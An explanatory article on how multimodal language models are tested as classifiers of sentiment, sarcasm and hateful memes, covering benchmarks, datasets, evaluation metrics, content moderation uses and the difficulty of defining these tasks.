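# Testing multimodal language models on sentiment, sarcasm and hateful memes

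## What does it mean to classify an image together with its text?

A multimodal language model, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, takes images as well as text. Most people use these models as assistants that answer questions about a photo, but researchers and companies also use them as classifiers. They give the model a social media post, often a picture with some words, and ask for a single label such as "positive", "sarcastic" or "hateful". An image and the words published with it, either as a caption or printed on the image, form a text-image pair. The label applies to the pair as one message.

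Classifying an image together with its text is harder than it sounds, because the feeling or the insult may lie in neither one alone. According to *Hateful Memes Challenge and Dataset*, Meta's web page for a 2020 competition, people grasp a meme's combined meaning without effort, but a machine that analyses the words and the photo separately will miss it. *LLaVAC* (2025), a sentiment classifier built on the multimodal language model LLaVA, is prompted for one label for the image, one for the text and, most relevant here, one for the two together.

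### From a post to a label

Most multimodal language models share a design that *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (Harwath, Raj and colleagues, 2026) describes as an image encoder and a separately trained language model joined by a connector. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) explains how these parts work together. A typical encoder cuts the image into small squares, for example 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each square into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The connector converts these vectors into a form that the language model can process alongside its vectors for words. The language model then generates an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of each token depends on the image, the text and the tokens already produced. Classification uses the same process, with the label generated as a very short answer.

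A few recent models don't use a separate encoder. Google's Gemma-4 12B feeds patches of raw pixels almost directly into the language model. Harwath and colleagues gave it photographs with no caption, the right caption or a caption from another photograph, and compared its internal representations of the image at each of its 48 layers. The representations stayed nearly identical up to layer 12 and then diverged quickly. So even this model at first processes the picture more or less independently of the words, which affect the result only later.

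The model receives two kinds of text. The text context is the words that belong to the post, and the prompt is the instruction that the tester writes. The prompts in *MM-BIGBENCH* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) name the task, define it, list the permitted labels and prescribe the form of the answer, for instance "Return label only without any other text". The tester then compares the model's answer with a label that people gave the same post.

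### Sentiment, sarcasm and hate

Suppose someone posts a photo of children on a sunny beach with the caption "Best week of the year!" Multimodal sentiment analysis classifies the overall feeling of the pair, which here is "positive". Many datasets use three labels (positive, neutral and negative), though TumEmo has seven. In this post, the words and picture express the same feeling. *MM-INSTRUCTEVAL* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example, in which a blue sky strengthens the good mood of the phrase "summer fun day".

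*A Survey of Multimodal Sarcasm Detection* (Farabi, Ranasinghe and colleagues, 2024) defines sarcasm as conveying the opposite of what an utterance literally means. The task is to decide whether the text that accompanies an image is sarcastic, so there are two labels. *Multi-Modal Sarcasm Detection in Twitter with Hierarchical Fusion Model* (Cai, Cai and Wan, 2019) gives the example of a tweet that reads "What a wonderful weather!" above a picture of dark clouds. Nobody could be certain from the words alone what the writer meant. The picture matters less in another of the paper's examples, a tweet which protests that everything is "totally normal" and adds hashtags about heat and climate change. The words already suggest sarcasm, and the image only confirms it.

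Hateful meme detection is the task of deciding whether a meme attacks people for belonging to a group. Kiela, Firooz and colleagues (2020), in *The Hateful Memes Challenge*, define hate speech as a direct or indirect attack on people based on characteristics such as ethnicity, religion, sex or disability. An attack can be violent or dehumanising speech, a statement of inferiority or a call for exclusion, though exactly where that line falls is open to dispute. They use a mild example to avoid printing real hate speech in a prominent place. The words "love the way you smell today" are a compliment over a photo of roses but an insult over a photo of a skunk, even though the sentence and the skunk photo are each harmless on their own. This insult is not hate speech under the definition, since it attacks no group, but real hateful memes can work in the same way.

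The three tasks overlap. The skunk meme is negative in sentiment and sarcastic, and a version aimed at an ethnic group would also be hateful. A dataset records only the label its makers asked for.

### Datasets, human labels and zero-shot testing

A dataset for one of these tasks is a collection of text-image pairs, each with a label that researchers treat as correct. The labels come from people. Kiela and colleagues used annotators who had trained for four hours to apply the definition of hate speech. Cai and colleagues relied on the hashtags that people put in their own tweets, labelling a tweet sarcastic if it had a hashtag such as #sarcasm and not sarcastic if it didn't. The examples meant for evaluation were also checked by hand. In both datasets, an answer counts as correct if it matches the label, which doesn't establish that the model understood the post.

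Researchers usually divide a dataset into parts. Cai and colleagues used 19,816 tweets for training and 2,410 for development (choosing settings), and kept back 2,409 as the test set for the final score. A model can memorise its training examples, so its score on those would show little about how well it classifies new posts.

Multimodal language models are commonly tested either after fine-tuning or zero-shot. In fine-tuning, researchers take a general model and train it further on labelled examples of the task. In zero-shot testing, they give the model only an instruction and the post, with no training for the task and no worked examples. *MM-INSTRUCTEVAL* tested 45 language models this way, 36 of them multimodal, to measure their ability without specialised training. Scores from the two methods are not directly comparable, because fine-tuning on thousands of memes teaches a model how one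 group of annotators applied the word "hateful", while a zero-shot model has only its general training and whatever the prompt explains.

The term "zero-shot" also needs checking wherever it appears. Yang and colleagues list the datasets that each of their models was trained on, and for one model, Lynx, the list includes the hateful memes data they tested it on. For closed models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3, they mark the overlap as unknown. *LLaVAC* describes a model fine-tuned for sentiment as working in a "zero-shot classification setting", apparently because the prompt contains no worked examples, but the definition above would class it as fine-tuned.

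### Measuring agreement with the labels

The table below shows an invented test set of ten memes, three of them hateful according to the human label. The classifier gives each meme a score between 0 and 1 and predicts "hateful" when the score is above 0.5.

| Meme | Human label | Score | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | hateful | 0.90 | hateful | correct |
| 2 | hateful | 0.45 | not hateful | miss |
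| 3 | hateful | 0.30 | not hateful | miss |
| 4 | not hateful | 0.70 | hateful | false alarm |
| 5 | not hateful | 0.40 | not hateful | correct |
| 6 | not hateful | 0.35 | not hateful | correct |
| 7 | not hateful | 0.20 | not hateful | correct |
| 8 | not hateful | 0.15 | not hateful | correct |
| 9 | not hateful | 0.10 | not hateful | correct |
| 10 | not hateful | 0.05 | not hateful | correct |

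Accuracy is the share of predictions that match the label, here 7 out of 10, or 0.70. It is easy to misread, because a program that answered "not hateful" every time would also score 0.70 on these memes without processing any of them. The same happens with real data. Always answering "not sarcastic" on the test set of Cai and colleagues gives an accuracy of 60%.

Precision and recall look at one class at a time. Precision is the share of the classifier's "hateful" verdicts that are right. It made two and one was right, so precision is 0.50. Recall is the share of the hateful memes that it found, one in three, or 0.33. The F1 score combines them in a harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of the two values:

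F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.50 × 0.33 ÷ (0.50 + 0.33) = 0.40

F1 can also reward a program that gives every meme the same label. Labelling all ten memes "hateful" would give a precision of 0.30, a recall of 1.00 and an F1 of 0.46, which is higher than the 0.40 scored by the classifier in the table. Macro-F1 addresses this by computing F1 for each class and taking the plain average, so that each class counts equally however few examples it has. For the class "not hateful", the classifier has a precision of 6/8, a recall of 6/7 and an F1 of 0.80, so its macro-F1 is (0.40 + 0.80) ÷ 2 = 0.60. Always answering "not hateful" gives a macro-F1 of 0.41, and always answering "hateful" gives 0.23.

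All of these numbers depend on where the tester sets the cut-off, but AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not. It is the probability that a randomly chosen hateful meme gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. The table contains 3 × 7 = 21 such pairs, and the hateful meme has the higher score in 17 of them, so AUROC is 17/21, or 0.81. Random scores would give about 0.50. Kiela and colleagues recommend AUROC as the main measure for their dataset. They also recommend reporting accuracy, a simpler measure that is less misleading when half of the test memes are hateful, as in their dataset. A language model that returns only a word gives no score, so the tester has to derive one, for instance from the probability that the model assigned to the word "hateful".

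Cohen's kappa usually serves a different purpose, which is to check how far two human annotators agree. Imagine that the "human label" and "prediction" columns came from two people. They agree on 7 memes out of 10, which sounds respectable. But the first person calls 30% of the memes hateful and the second 20%, and two people who handed out labels at random at those rates would agree on 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 62% of them. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most that was possible:

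kappa = (0.70 − 0.62) ÷ (1 − 0.62) = 0.21

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kiela and colleagues report a kappa of 0.684 for their annotators' ratings of hatefulness and call it "moderate". The annotators were trained and had a written definition, so some of the answers counted as a model's mistakes will be on memes that careful readers disagree about.

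### Who uses such classifiers, and what mistakes cost

Cai and colleagues mention customer service, opinion mining and harassment detection as uses for sarcasm detection. A company that counts praise and complaints online will miscount if it treats "great service, as always" as praise when the attached photo shows a smashed parcel. Each such mistake does limited damage, and some cancel out in a large sample.

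Content moderation is the larger use, and mistakes matter more there because each decision affects a particular post and its author. Platforms receive far more posts than people could inspect. By June 2026, language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of the review requests at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and the company aimed for 90% or more in some categories by the end of the year (Wallace, 2026, *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway*). People still set the policies and make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts, according to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI*.

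In Meta's tests, the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and found 10% more violations. But employees told the Guardian that the systems struggle with nuance, especially outside English, and often remove posts that should stay, according to Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*. Both accounts could be true, because the company's figures are averages, and a system can improve on average while it does worse on irony or on memes in Portuguese.

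An average also doesn't show which kind of mistake the classifier makes. If the tester lowers the cut-off in the table from 0.5 to 0.25, the classifier catches all three hateful memes but flags three harmless ones, and its accuracy is still 0.70. The higher cut-off leaves two attacks online where the people they target can see them, while the lower one causes three people to lose a post that broke no rule. Timing can make a wrongful removal worse. On 17 October 2026 Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a US protest coalition, for about 90 minutes at the height of a day of action meant to encourage early voting. Meta blamed its automated systems. The case shows the harm a false alarm can do, but it is not evidence about meme classifiers, because Meta's explanations concerned unusual account activity.

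How common hate is on a platform matters as much as the cut-off. Suppose a classifier flags 90% of hateful memes and 5% of harmless ones. On a test set that is half hateful, like that of Kiela and colleagues, its precision (the share of flagged memes that are hateful) is about 95%. On a platform where only 100 of 10,000 memes are hateful, it would flag 90 hateful memes and 495 harmless ones, and its precision would fall to about 15%.

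## What do visual question answering and text-reading benchmarks leave unmeasured?

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, used for comparing models. Most benchmarks for multimodal language models use visual question answering (VQA), which asks a model questions it can answer from an image, such as how many wheels a photo shows. Some also test optical character recognition (OCR), the ability to read words inside an image. Both abilities help a model interpret a meme, but Yang and colleagues argue in *MM-BIGBENCH* and *MM-INSTRUCTEVAL* that testing them doesn't show whether a model understands an image and a text together.

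### Two inputs or three

In ordinary VQA, a model gets only an image and a question. Tests of sentiment, sarcasm and hate add a third input, the text that accompanies the image. For example, a tweet might praise the weather above a picture of dark clouds. A model can tell what the weather is like from the picture alone, but to tell whether the tweet is sarcastic, it has to notice that the picture and the words clash.

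Yang and colleagues name four abilities that such tasks require beyond the traditional ones:

- Alignment is matching words to parts of the image, for example the name "Lady Gaga" to the person on the left.
- Fusion is combining evidence from both, as in the "summer fun day" example.
- Content understanding is interpreting what the combination conveys, such as irony.
- Reasoning is reaching a conclusion that neither the words nor the image states.

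These descriptions overlap, and each dataset yields a single accuracy rather than a separate score for each ability. If a model calls the weather tweet sincere, the score doesn't show whether it failed to connect the words with the clouds or connected them and missed the irony.

It is also hard to define which tasks need image and text together, and the two papers classify ScienceQA differently. *MM-BIGBENCH* treats this set of school science questions with pictures as a test of traditional abilities, while *MM-INSTRUCTEVAL* groups it with the tasks that need both image and text.

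### Which benchmarks include a text context

Yang and colleagues compared their benchmark with nine others and found that only one of the nine, MMMU, supplies a text context. The table lists six of the nine.

| Benchmark | What it covers | Form of answer | Text context |
|---|---|---|---|
| MME | Perception (including OCR) and cognition (including arithmetic and translation) | Yes or no | No |
| MMBench | A broad range of vision and language abilities | Multiple choice | No |
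| SEED-Bench | 19,000 questions on images and video, in 12 categories | Multiple choice | No |
| LVLM-eHub | 47 existing vision and language benchmarks | Multiple choice or open | No |
| MM-Vet | 16 tasks that draw on six core abilities | Multiple choice or open | No |
| MMMU | College-level questions in six fields, from art to engineering | Multiple choice or open | Yes |

A "yes" in the last column doesn't mean that a benchmark covers sentiment, sarcasm or hate, because a text context can be very different things. One ScienceQA question asks whether sandstone or shale is more likely to form from sediment in a desert. Its context explains that the picture shows a desert in Asia and that deserts get little rain. Nobody is expressing a feeling or making a joke in this background text, so there is no intention to work out. The text also describes the picture, so a model hardly needs the image.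 MMMU is much harder, but it too tests academic knowledge rather than understanding of what someone meant by a post.

A benchmark without a separate text context could still measure whether a model understands what a person is conveying, if its questions asked about that. Many memes have their words printed on the image, so a tester could supply just the meme and the question "Is this hateful?", exactly as in VQA. But the traditional abilities that Yang and colleagues list are things like recognition, OCR and spatial reasoning.

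### One meme, four questions

The meme captioned "love the way you smell today" illustrates the gap. Suppose a tester asks four questions about the version with a skunk and the version with roses.

| Question | Skunk version | Roses version | Ability tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is in the picture? | A skunk | Roses | Recognition |
| Which words appear on it? | "love the way you smell today" | "love the way you smell today" | OCR |
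| How does the thing in the picture smell? | Bad | Good | Recognition and general knowledge |
| Is the remark a compliment? | No, an insult | Yes | Combining image and words |

A model can answer the first three questions without relating the words to the picture. It could therefore get full marks on a benchmark made up of such questions and still call both memes compliments, since the sentence on its own is friendly. To answer the last question, it has to work out that "you" is the reader, that the picture stands for how the reader smells, and that the praise therefore can't be sincere.

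*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of hateful memes, reports that the model Qwen2-7B gave a perfect literal description of a meme about a "family trip in Mexico" but missed the cruel irony that makes it hateful. This single example shows that a model can fail in this way, but not how often it happens.

### Do general scores predict scores on these tasks?

Separate tests for sarcasm and hate are useful if models can do well on general benchmarks but badly on these tasks. One pair of results in *MM-BIGBENCH* seems to show this. The model LaVIN-13B scored 77.5% on ScienceQA but 49.6% on hateful memes, where guessing between the two labels would give about 50%. This is weak evidence, because LaVIN's developers had trained it specifically for ScienceQA, so its high score there is a poor measure of its general ability. Yang and colleagues themselves call this training unfair to the other models.

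BLIP-2 is a better example because it had no such training. It scored 74.2% on ScienceQA and 58.0% on hateful memes, but one test may simply be harder than the other. A more useful measure is the correlation between the two scores, which shows whether the same models do well on both tests. A correlation of 1 means that the scores rise together in a straight line, and 0 means that they have no linear relation. Across the 14 multimodal models in *MM-BIGBENCH*, the correlation between ScienceQA and hateful memes is about 0.47, which is moderate.

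The larger set of results in *MM-INSTRUCTEVAL*, however, counts against a strong version of the argument, in which general benchmarks measure something quite separate from these tasks. Across its 36 multimodal models, accuracy on MMMU, a difficult exam with no memes in it, has a correlation of about 0.90 with accuracy on hateful memes, 0.77 with sarcasm and 0.5 with MVSA-Single, a dataset of posts with sentiment labels. MMMU therefore ranks these models in almost the same order as the hateful memes test does.

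The 0.90 correlation is fairly robust, staying at about 0.90 when the five closed models and three older ones are left out. Both groups give some reason to doubt the original figure. Yang and colleagues ran four of the closed models on only about 10% of each dataset, or roughly 50 memes, so one meme changes those scores by two percentage points. The three older models scored around 40% or less on hateful memes. Scores that far below chance probably mean that many of their answers were neither of the permitted labels, so the ability to follow instructions may account for part of the correlation across all the models.

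The correlation is hard to interpret. The 36 models range from early open ones to GPT-4o, and newer models tend to be better at nearly everything, so two abilities can improve together without being the same. Models with equal general scores can also differ a lot on sarcasm. Qwen2-VL-72B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B both score 44.9% on MMMU, but the first scores 76.2% on sarcasm and the second 64.3%. MMMU is a poor guide to sentiment scores. LLaVA-v0-13B has the lowest MMMU score, 15.2%, yet its 73.1% on MVSA-Single beats Qwen2.5-VL-7B's 68.5%. That result may reflect the sentiment labels, or how much the words alone reveal the answer, as much as the models' abilities.

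The evidence supports a weaker claim than Yang and colleagues make. General benchmarks can help choose which models to try first for hateful memes, but they don't show how many memes a model will get wrong or what kind of mistakes it will make. They are less useful for sarcasm and sentiment.

### What happened when researchers tested social media tasks

Jin, Choi and colleagues (2024) built *MM-Soc*, a social media benchmark, from existing datasets and a new collection of about two million YouTube videos. Its ten tasks include hate, sarcasm, sentiment, humour, misinformation and OCR. They tested ten open models from four families zero-shot. The table gives macro-F1 for the five tasks that concern a meme's meaning.

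| Task | Random answers | Best of the ten models | Models better than random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 0.500 | 0.587 | 5 |
| Sarcasm | 0.460 | 0.512 | 3 |
| Sentiment | 0.286 | 0.335 | 4 |
| Humour | 0.467 | 0.556 | 2 |
| Offensiveness | 0.493 | 0.484 | 0 |

Jin and colleagues blame these very poor results on the models' training, which consisted mainly of tasks such as captioning, object detection and VQA and rarely required social knowledge or subjective judgement. That would explain how a model can describe pictures well but interpret memes badly, though they didn't test this by changing the training mix.

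*MM-Soc* also tests OCR on memes from the same datasets, so the two scores can be compared. BLIP-2 with the OPT-2.7B language model had the best OCR score, 0.723, but the lowest hate detection score of the ten models, 0.369. LLaMA-Adapter-v2 had by far the lowest OCR score, 0.111, but scored 0.524 for hate detection. Across all ten models, the correlation between the two tasks is about −0.3. With so few models, and hate detection scores so close to random, this is not evidence that better reading harms hate detection. The results do show that a good OCR score did not guarantee a good hate detection score.

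BLIP-2's low score on memes may reflect a failure to follow instructions more than a failure to understand hate. On the two misinformation datasets, the model gave an answer in the requested form only 21% and 11% of the time, and it may have done the same with memes.

All ten models are old, and the largest use language models of about 13 billion parameters, so their scores are a poor guide to what current systems can do. More recent results are better but far from perfect. In *From Recognition to Reasoning* (2025), which introduces the MemeMind dataset of harmful memes, three general-purpose models reached F1 scores of 71%, 66% and 69%. The paper concludes that size and general ability don't guarantee good detection. Disputable labels could also account for some of the shortfall.

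### Tests of implied meaning

Other researchers have tried to test implied meaning more broadly, without asking for a label like "hateful". *Computational Humor with Multimodal LLMs* (2026), a survey of work on memes, cartoons and comics, ranks recognising humour as the easiest ability, followed by explaining it and then producing it. Most of the classification tasks in *MM-Soc* are at the first level, where a model can give the right label without being able to explain the joke.

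*II-Bench* (2024) tests the second level with multiple-choice questions. One shows a comic and asks what comment on society a character's party costume might represent. According to *MetaphorStar* (2026), II-Bench was the first English benchmark for the implied meaning of images, and CII-Bench later did the same for Chinese images. With six options, guessing scores about 17%, compared with 50% when the choice is between "hateful" and "not hateful". But the options also help the model, because it only has to pick the most plausible interpretation, whereas someone reading a comic has to come up with one. Many of the images are also complete works, such as comics, rather than photos that someone has posted with a remark.

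*VAGUE* (2024) is closer to the three-part input that Yang and colleagues describe. The model gets an image and a person's indirect remark about the scene, and chooses what the speaker wants. If someone in a freezing room with an open window says "Lovely fresh air in here", the intended message may be "close the window". *VAGUE* criticises earlier datasets because their images mostly contain one main object or person, while real scenes contain several that interact. This makes it a good test of whether a model can use an image to interpret someone's words. But it tests understanding of a speaker's intent, so a good score would not show that a model can judge whether a post attacks a group.

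*SNS-Bench-VL* (2025) covers eight social media tasks with 4,001 questions. An average over such a mixture can hide a weakness, as in *MM-Soc*, where LLaVA-v1.5-13B had the best average, helped by its lead in describing images, but its sarcasm score of 0.436 was below random.

### What developers report in late 2026

Developers now emphasise practical uses of vision. OpenAI's September 2026 release page, *GPT-6 Astra*, features ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can find the right item on a computer screen, and OSWorld, which tests whether it can complete tasks on a computer. GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, compared with 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November, includes sections on professional work, computer use, web design and cybersecurity.

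Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) mentions improvements in vision and has sections on coding, cybersecurity, and science and engineering. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the abilities Anthropic highlighted in the earlier Fable 5 were reading precise figures from scientific illustrations, rebuilding a web app from screenshots and playing a Pokémon game from images of the screen. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), a comparison by the independent tester Artificial Analysis, includes Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Its main findings concern science, factual knowledge, 3D design and robotics.

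None of these headline results is about sentiment, sarcasm or hate. Developers may test hateful content as part of their safety work, but testing whether a model refuses to write a hateful caption is different from testing whether it recognises one in someone's post.

The newer tests go well beyond the VQA of 2023. To fill in a form on a screen, a model must use image and text together, combining an instruction, the words on the screen and the position of the buttons. But a button labelled "Submit" is meant literally, unlike some captions under photos. Current models probably classify hateful memes better than those in *MM-INSTRUCTEVAL* did, given the correlation with MMMU. It is hard to infer how much better, because the highest MMMU score behind that correlation was only 58%.

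## Where does the task begin and end?

Testing sentiment, sarcasm and hate separately from ordinary VQA makes sense only if the tasks differ. In *MM-BIGBENCH* (2023), Yang and colleagues called this group of tasks "multimodal content comprehension" but admitted that "precisely defining the boundaries" of the group is hard, because a single post can also require a model to read words in the image or work out where things are. A year later, in *MM-INSTRUCTEVAL*, they renamed the group "multimodal reasoning tasks with vision-text contexts" and gave a similar warning.

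The contents changed along with the name. The later benchmark adds the MMMU exam and AlgoPuzzleVQA, a set of picture puzzles about logic, graphs and search. "Content comprehension" suggests understanding what a post conveys, which doesn't fit a graph puzzle well. The newer name describes the form of the input, so it covers puzzles that combine a picture with explanatory text.

### Do the four abilities mark a boundary?

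The four abilities that Yang and colleagues list (alignment, fusion, content understanding and reasoning) all overlap with those that older benchmarks test.

VQA needs alignment too, since a model can't count the wheels in a photo without matching the word "wheels" to the right shapes. Matching the name "Lady Gaga" to a person also requires knowing what the singer looks like. If the only clue were a name on a sign, the model would also need OCR.

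Fusion happens whenever a model uses a picture to answer a written question, though in a tweet the words come from the person who posted it rather than from the tester. Other multimodal tasks also require reasoning beyond what the input states. For example, the questions about images in OK-VQA, a 2019 benchmark, require outside knowledge.

Of the four abilities, content understanding is the strongest candidate for something new, because its example is irony. But Yang and colleagues define it as interpreting information across modalities (kinds of input, such as text and images), which would also cover reading a chart with its caption. The four abilities describe what a model does with a post, but they don't show which datasets belong in the group.

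### Three possible criteria

A clearer boundary needs a rule that someone could apply to a test item. The arguments of Yang and colleagues suggest three:

- Supplied text: the model receives some words in addition to the question.
- Joint need: neither the image nor the words are enough on their own.
- Author's meaning: the question is about what the author of the post conveys, not about what the image shows.

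The table applies them to some awkward cases, nearly all of them from the two benchmarks.

| Case | Supplied text | Joint need | Author's meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | Yes | Often not | No |
| MMMU | Yes | Probably | Rarely |
| Relation extraction | Yes | Often not | Only loosely |
| A tweet whose words settle the sentiment | Yes | No | Yes |
| A video cut to one random frame | Yes | Rarely | Yes |
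| A meme with its words inside the image | Depends on the prompt | Varies | Yes |

Supplied text is the easiest criterion to check but the least informative, because it depends on how the tester arranges the prompt. If someone moved the ScienceQA sentences about deserts from the "context" field into the question, the item would fail the criterion without becoming a different task. The extra text may also make little difference. Yang and colleagues ran ScienceQA with and without its context on 14 multimodal models. Eight scored higher with it, five lower and one the same, and the average gain was only 0.7 percentage points. The criterion includes school science questions but excludes a meme if the tester supplies only the picture.

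Joint need comes closest to Yang and colleagues' stated reason for building their benchmarks, which is that an image alone is not enough for these tasks. But by their own account, most of their datasets don't meet the joint-need standard. They write in *MM-INSTRUCTEVAL* that most "could rely on text context for inference", and name as exceptions AlgoPuzzleVQA and MMMU, the two datasets least like a social media post. These exceptions also rest on judgement, because they did not run text-only models on either dataset.

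In relation extraction, the model gets a tweet with a picture and must choose one of 19 relations, such as "peer", "couple" or "siblings", between two people or things named in the tweet. One tweet lists four athletes "as recruits at Ohio State", which strongly suggests that any two of them are peers, whatever the picture shows. In *MM-BIGBENCH*, ChatGPT had the highest score on this task, 38.3%, although it received no images.

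The video datasets, MOSI and MOSEI, contain clips of people talking to a camera. Most of the models accept only single images, so Yang and colleagues extracted one frame per second and picked one at random. A speaker's tone of voice and changing expression might well alter the meaning of the words, but a random frame preserves almost none of that. On the two-label version of MOSI, ChatGPT and another text-only model, Flan-T5-XXL, both scored 89.6%, slightly above the best multimodal model's 89.0%. Showing the models three frames and taking a vote gave much the same results as showing one.

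Requiring that a post need both its image and its text also excludes posts that clearly belong. A tweet reading "I love this place" can be positive with or without its photo, and a racist slur is hateful above any picture. Van and Wu (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Hateful Content in Multimodal Memes with Vision-Language Models*, had GPT-4o sort 490 hateful memes from the dataset of Kiela and colleagues. It classified 349 as hateful in the image or the words alone, and only 141 as hateful through the combination. These labels come from a model, not human annotators, but even if they are only roughly right, a strict rule would discard most of the hateful memes. A model also has to check the picture before it can tell whether the words are enough, because "I love this place" means something else above a photo of a flooded campsite.

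The author's-meaning criterion handles these cases better. It keeps the obvious tweet and the slur, and it excludes ScienceQA, the puzzles and nearly all of MMMU, though an exam question about the message of a political cartoon could qualify. Relation extraction is borderline because the Ohio State tweet's author does convey that the athletes were recruits together. The criterion works only if it is limited to the author's attitude or purpose, such as praising, mocking or attacking. If it covered every fact the author conveys, almost any reading exercise would qualify.

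Even then, the definition is too broad, since it would include a sarcastic sentence with no picture and the random video frame. Requiring each item to be a text-image pair that someone published as one message excludes both. Whether an item needs both its text and its image to be understood is then more useful to record than to require, because it separates the posts that test the combination from those that don't. The definition is still hard to apply because dataset makers can't observe an author's purpose directly and have to infer it from hashtags or readers' judgement.

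### Memes and the transcript

A tester can give a model only the image of a meme, so that the model has to read the words printed on it, or can add a transcript. Yang and colleagues add a transcript, so their prompt for a meme about a truck and a dishwasher includes the joke as "Text input". A transcript lets a model that reads badly still interpret the meme, whereas a wrong answer based on the image alone may be a failure of reading or of interpretation.

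Transcripts have a small and inconsistent measured effect on hate detection. In *Detecting and Correcting Hate Speech in Multimodal Memes*, Van and Wu (2023) tested a version of LLaVA with and without the transcript on the Hateful Memes competition's two test sets, "seen" (1,000 memes) and the later "unseen" (2,000). They describe the benefit as about 1.3 to 2 AUROC points on a scale of 100, but their results show gains of 1.3 points on the seen set and only 0.2 on the unseen set. The figure of about 2 matches the gain in accuracy on the unseen set. In 2025, Van and Wu added two stronger models, GPT-4o and Gemini Pro Vision. The table gives each score without and then with the transcript.

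| Model | Test set | Accuracy (%) | AUROC (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | Seen | 63.00 → 62.50 | 65.77 → 67.07 |
| LLaVA | Unseen | 62.15 → 64.20 | 63.92 → 64.12 |
| Gemini Pro Vision | Seen | 66.10 → 67.30 | 70.04 → 66.94 |
| Gemini Pro Vision | Unseen | 70.70 → 71.40 | 69.10 → 69.36 |
| GPT-4o | Seen | 75.50 → 75.00 | 74.20 → 75.20 |
| GPT-4o | Unseen | 76.85 → 72.85 | 76.25 → 75.56 |

Most of these differences could be due to chance, which can shift accuracy by a point or more on a test of this size. GPT-4o's fall of four points on 2,000 memes is harder to attribute to chance, and Van and Wu don't explain it. A separate transcript may make the model give too much weight to the words and too little to the picture, but nobody has tested this on their data.

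Other research confirms that a model can read the words in an image correctly but use them less well than the same words given as text. In *Same Content, Different Answers*, Van Sprang, Samson and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models the same questions as text, as an image of the text, and as a mixture. The questions covered general knowledge, science and mathematics. They asked each model to transcribe the images and counted only the questions it transcribed perfectly. The most consistent model, GPT-5-mini, gave the same answer in all three formats 90.7% of the time, and the least consistent did so 6.6% of the time. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, GPT-4o-mini scored 84.4% with text and 77.0% with images.

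Telling a model to transcribe the words before answering did not reliably help. It raised Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's score on a set of arithmetic problems by 9.1 points but lowered GPT-4o-mini's score on MMLU by 5 points.

Some newer models have nearly closed the gap. In *VISTA-Bench*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) presented 1,500 questions, including some from MMMU, as text or as images of text. Gemini 3.1 Pro dropped only 1.6 points when the question came as an image, from 81.9% to 80.3%, while GPT-5.2 dropped 11.7, from 69.5% to 57.8%. Newer models have since replaced both. Liu and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to trouble reading the rendered words, but that can't be the whole explanation, because van Sprang and colleagues still found inconsistency after excluding every question a model had misread.

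The appearance of the text also matters, though the two groups found different effects. In one of the experiments by Liu and colleagues, a handwriting-style font cut a model's MMLU score from 68.5% to 64.5%. Van Sprang and colleagues saw no clear effect of font, but most of their models did better with coloured text than with black. Memes vary in both font and colour, but none of these questions were memes, so the size of the gap may not carry over to hate detection. The results are still a reason not to compare a score obtained with a transcript to one obtained without.

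Adding a transcript of the text in the image makes sense for studying interpretation, while leaving it out makes sense for testing a system that will receive only images. If a platform runs separate OCR software first, the fair test would use that software's output, including its errors, instead of a clean transcript.

### Borders between the labels

Sarcasm often reverses sentiment. One tweet pairs the text "What a wonderful weather!" with an image of dark clouds. An annotator who sees only the text would probably label it "positive", while one who also sees the image would label the pair "negative". A model that takes the tweet literally would get both sarcasm and sentiment wrong, so a single misunderstanding could count twice in a combined score.

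The label's wording can also change between the dataset and the test. Cai and colleagues built their dataset using hashtags such as #sarcasm, but *MM-BIGBENCH* prompts models to judge whether an image-text pair "contains irony". Irony is usually the broader term because it includes remarks that mock nobody.

Hate can also be sarcastic. *GOAT-Bench* (Lin, Luo and colleagues, 2024) describes a meme that combines a complaint about an expensive gas bill with a picture of Adolf Hitler. GPT-4V labelled it "not hateful". Its subsequent explanation identified irony but interpreted the joke as being about household expenses, missing the allusion to the gas chambers.

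GOAT-Bench is a set of 6,626 items for testing whether models recognise abuse in memes. It has five yes-or-no tasks.

| Label | What the definition requires | Items | Items with the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | An attack on people for a characteristic such as religion, sex or disability | 2,000 | 750 |
| Misogynistic | Shaming, stereotyping, objectification or violence aimed at women | 1,000 | 500 |
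| Offensive | An intention to damage the standing of a person or community | 743 | 305 |
| Sarcastic | A clash between the expression and the intended meaning | 1,820 | 910 |
| Harmful | The potential to harm a person, an organisation, a community or society | 1,063 | 444 |

The definitions overlap. A meme that calls women inferior would be hateful, misogynistic and harmful. Lin and colleagues state that hateful and offensive memes count as harmful, though some harmful memes are neither. But they took the items for each label from different existing datasets, and each item has an answer for only one label. The benchmark therefore can't show whether a model that classifies a meme as misogynistic also classifies it as harmful, or whether it confuses offensive memes with hateful ones.

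The labels also require different kinds of judgement. "Offensive" depends on intention, "sarcastic" on the way something is expressed, and "harmful" on possible effects. A false health claim could be harmful even if its author sincerely believes it and doesn't wish to hurt anyone, so defining the task by what the author meant would exclude part of it. There is also disagreement about whether a rude tone is enough to make a meme hateful.

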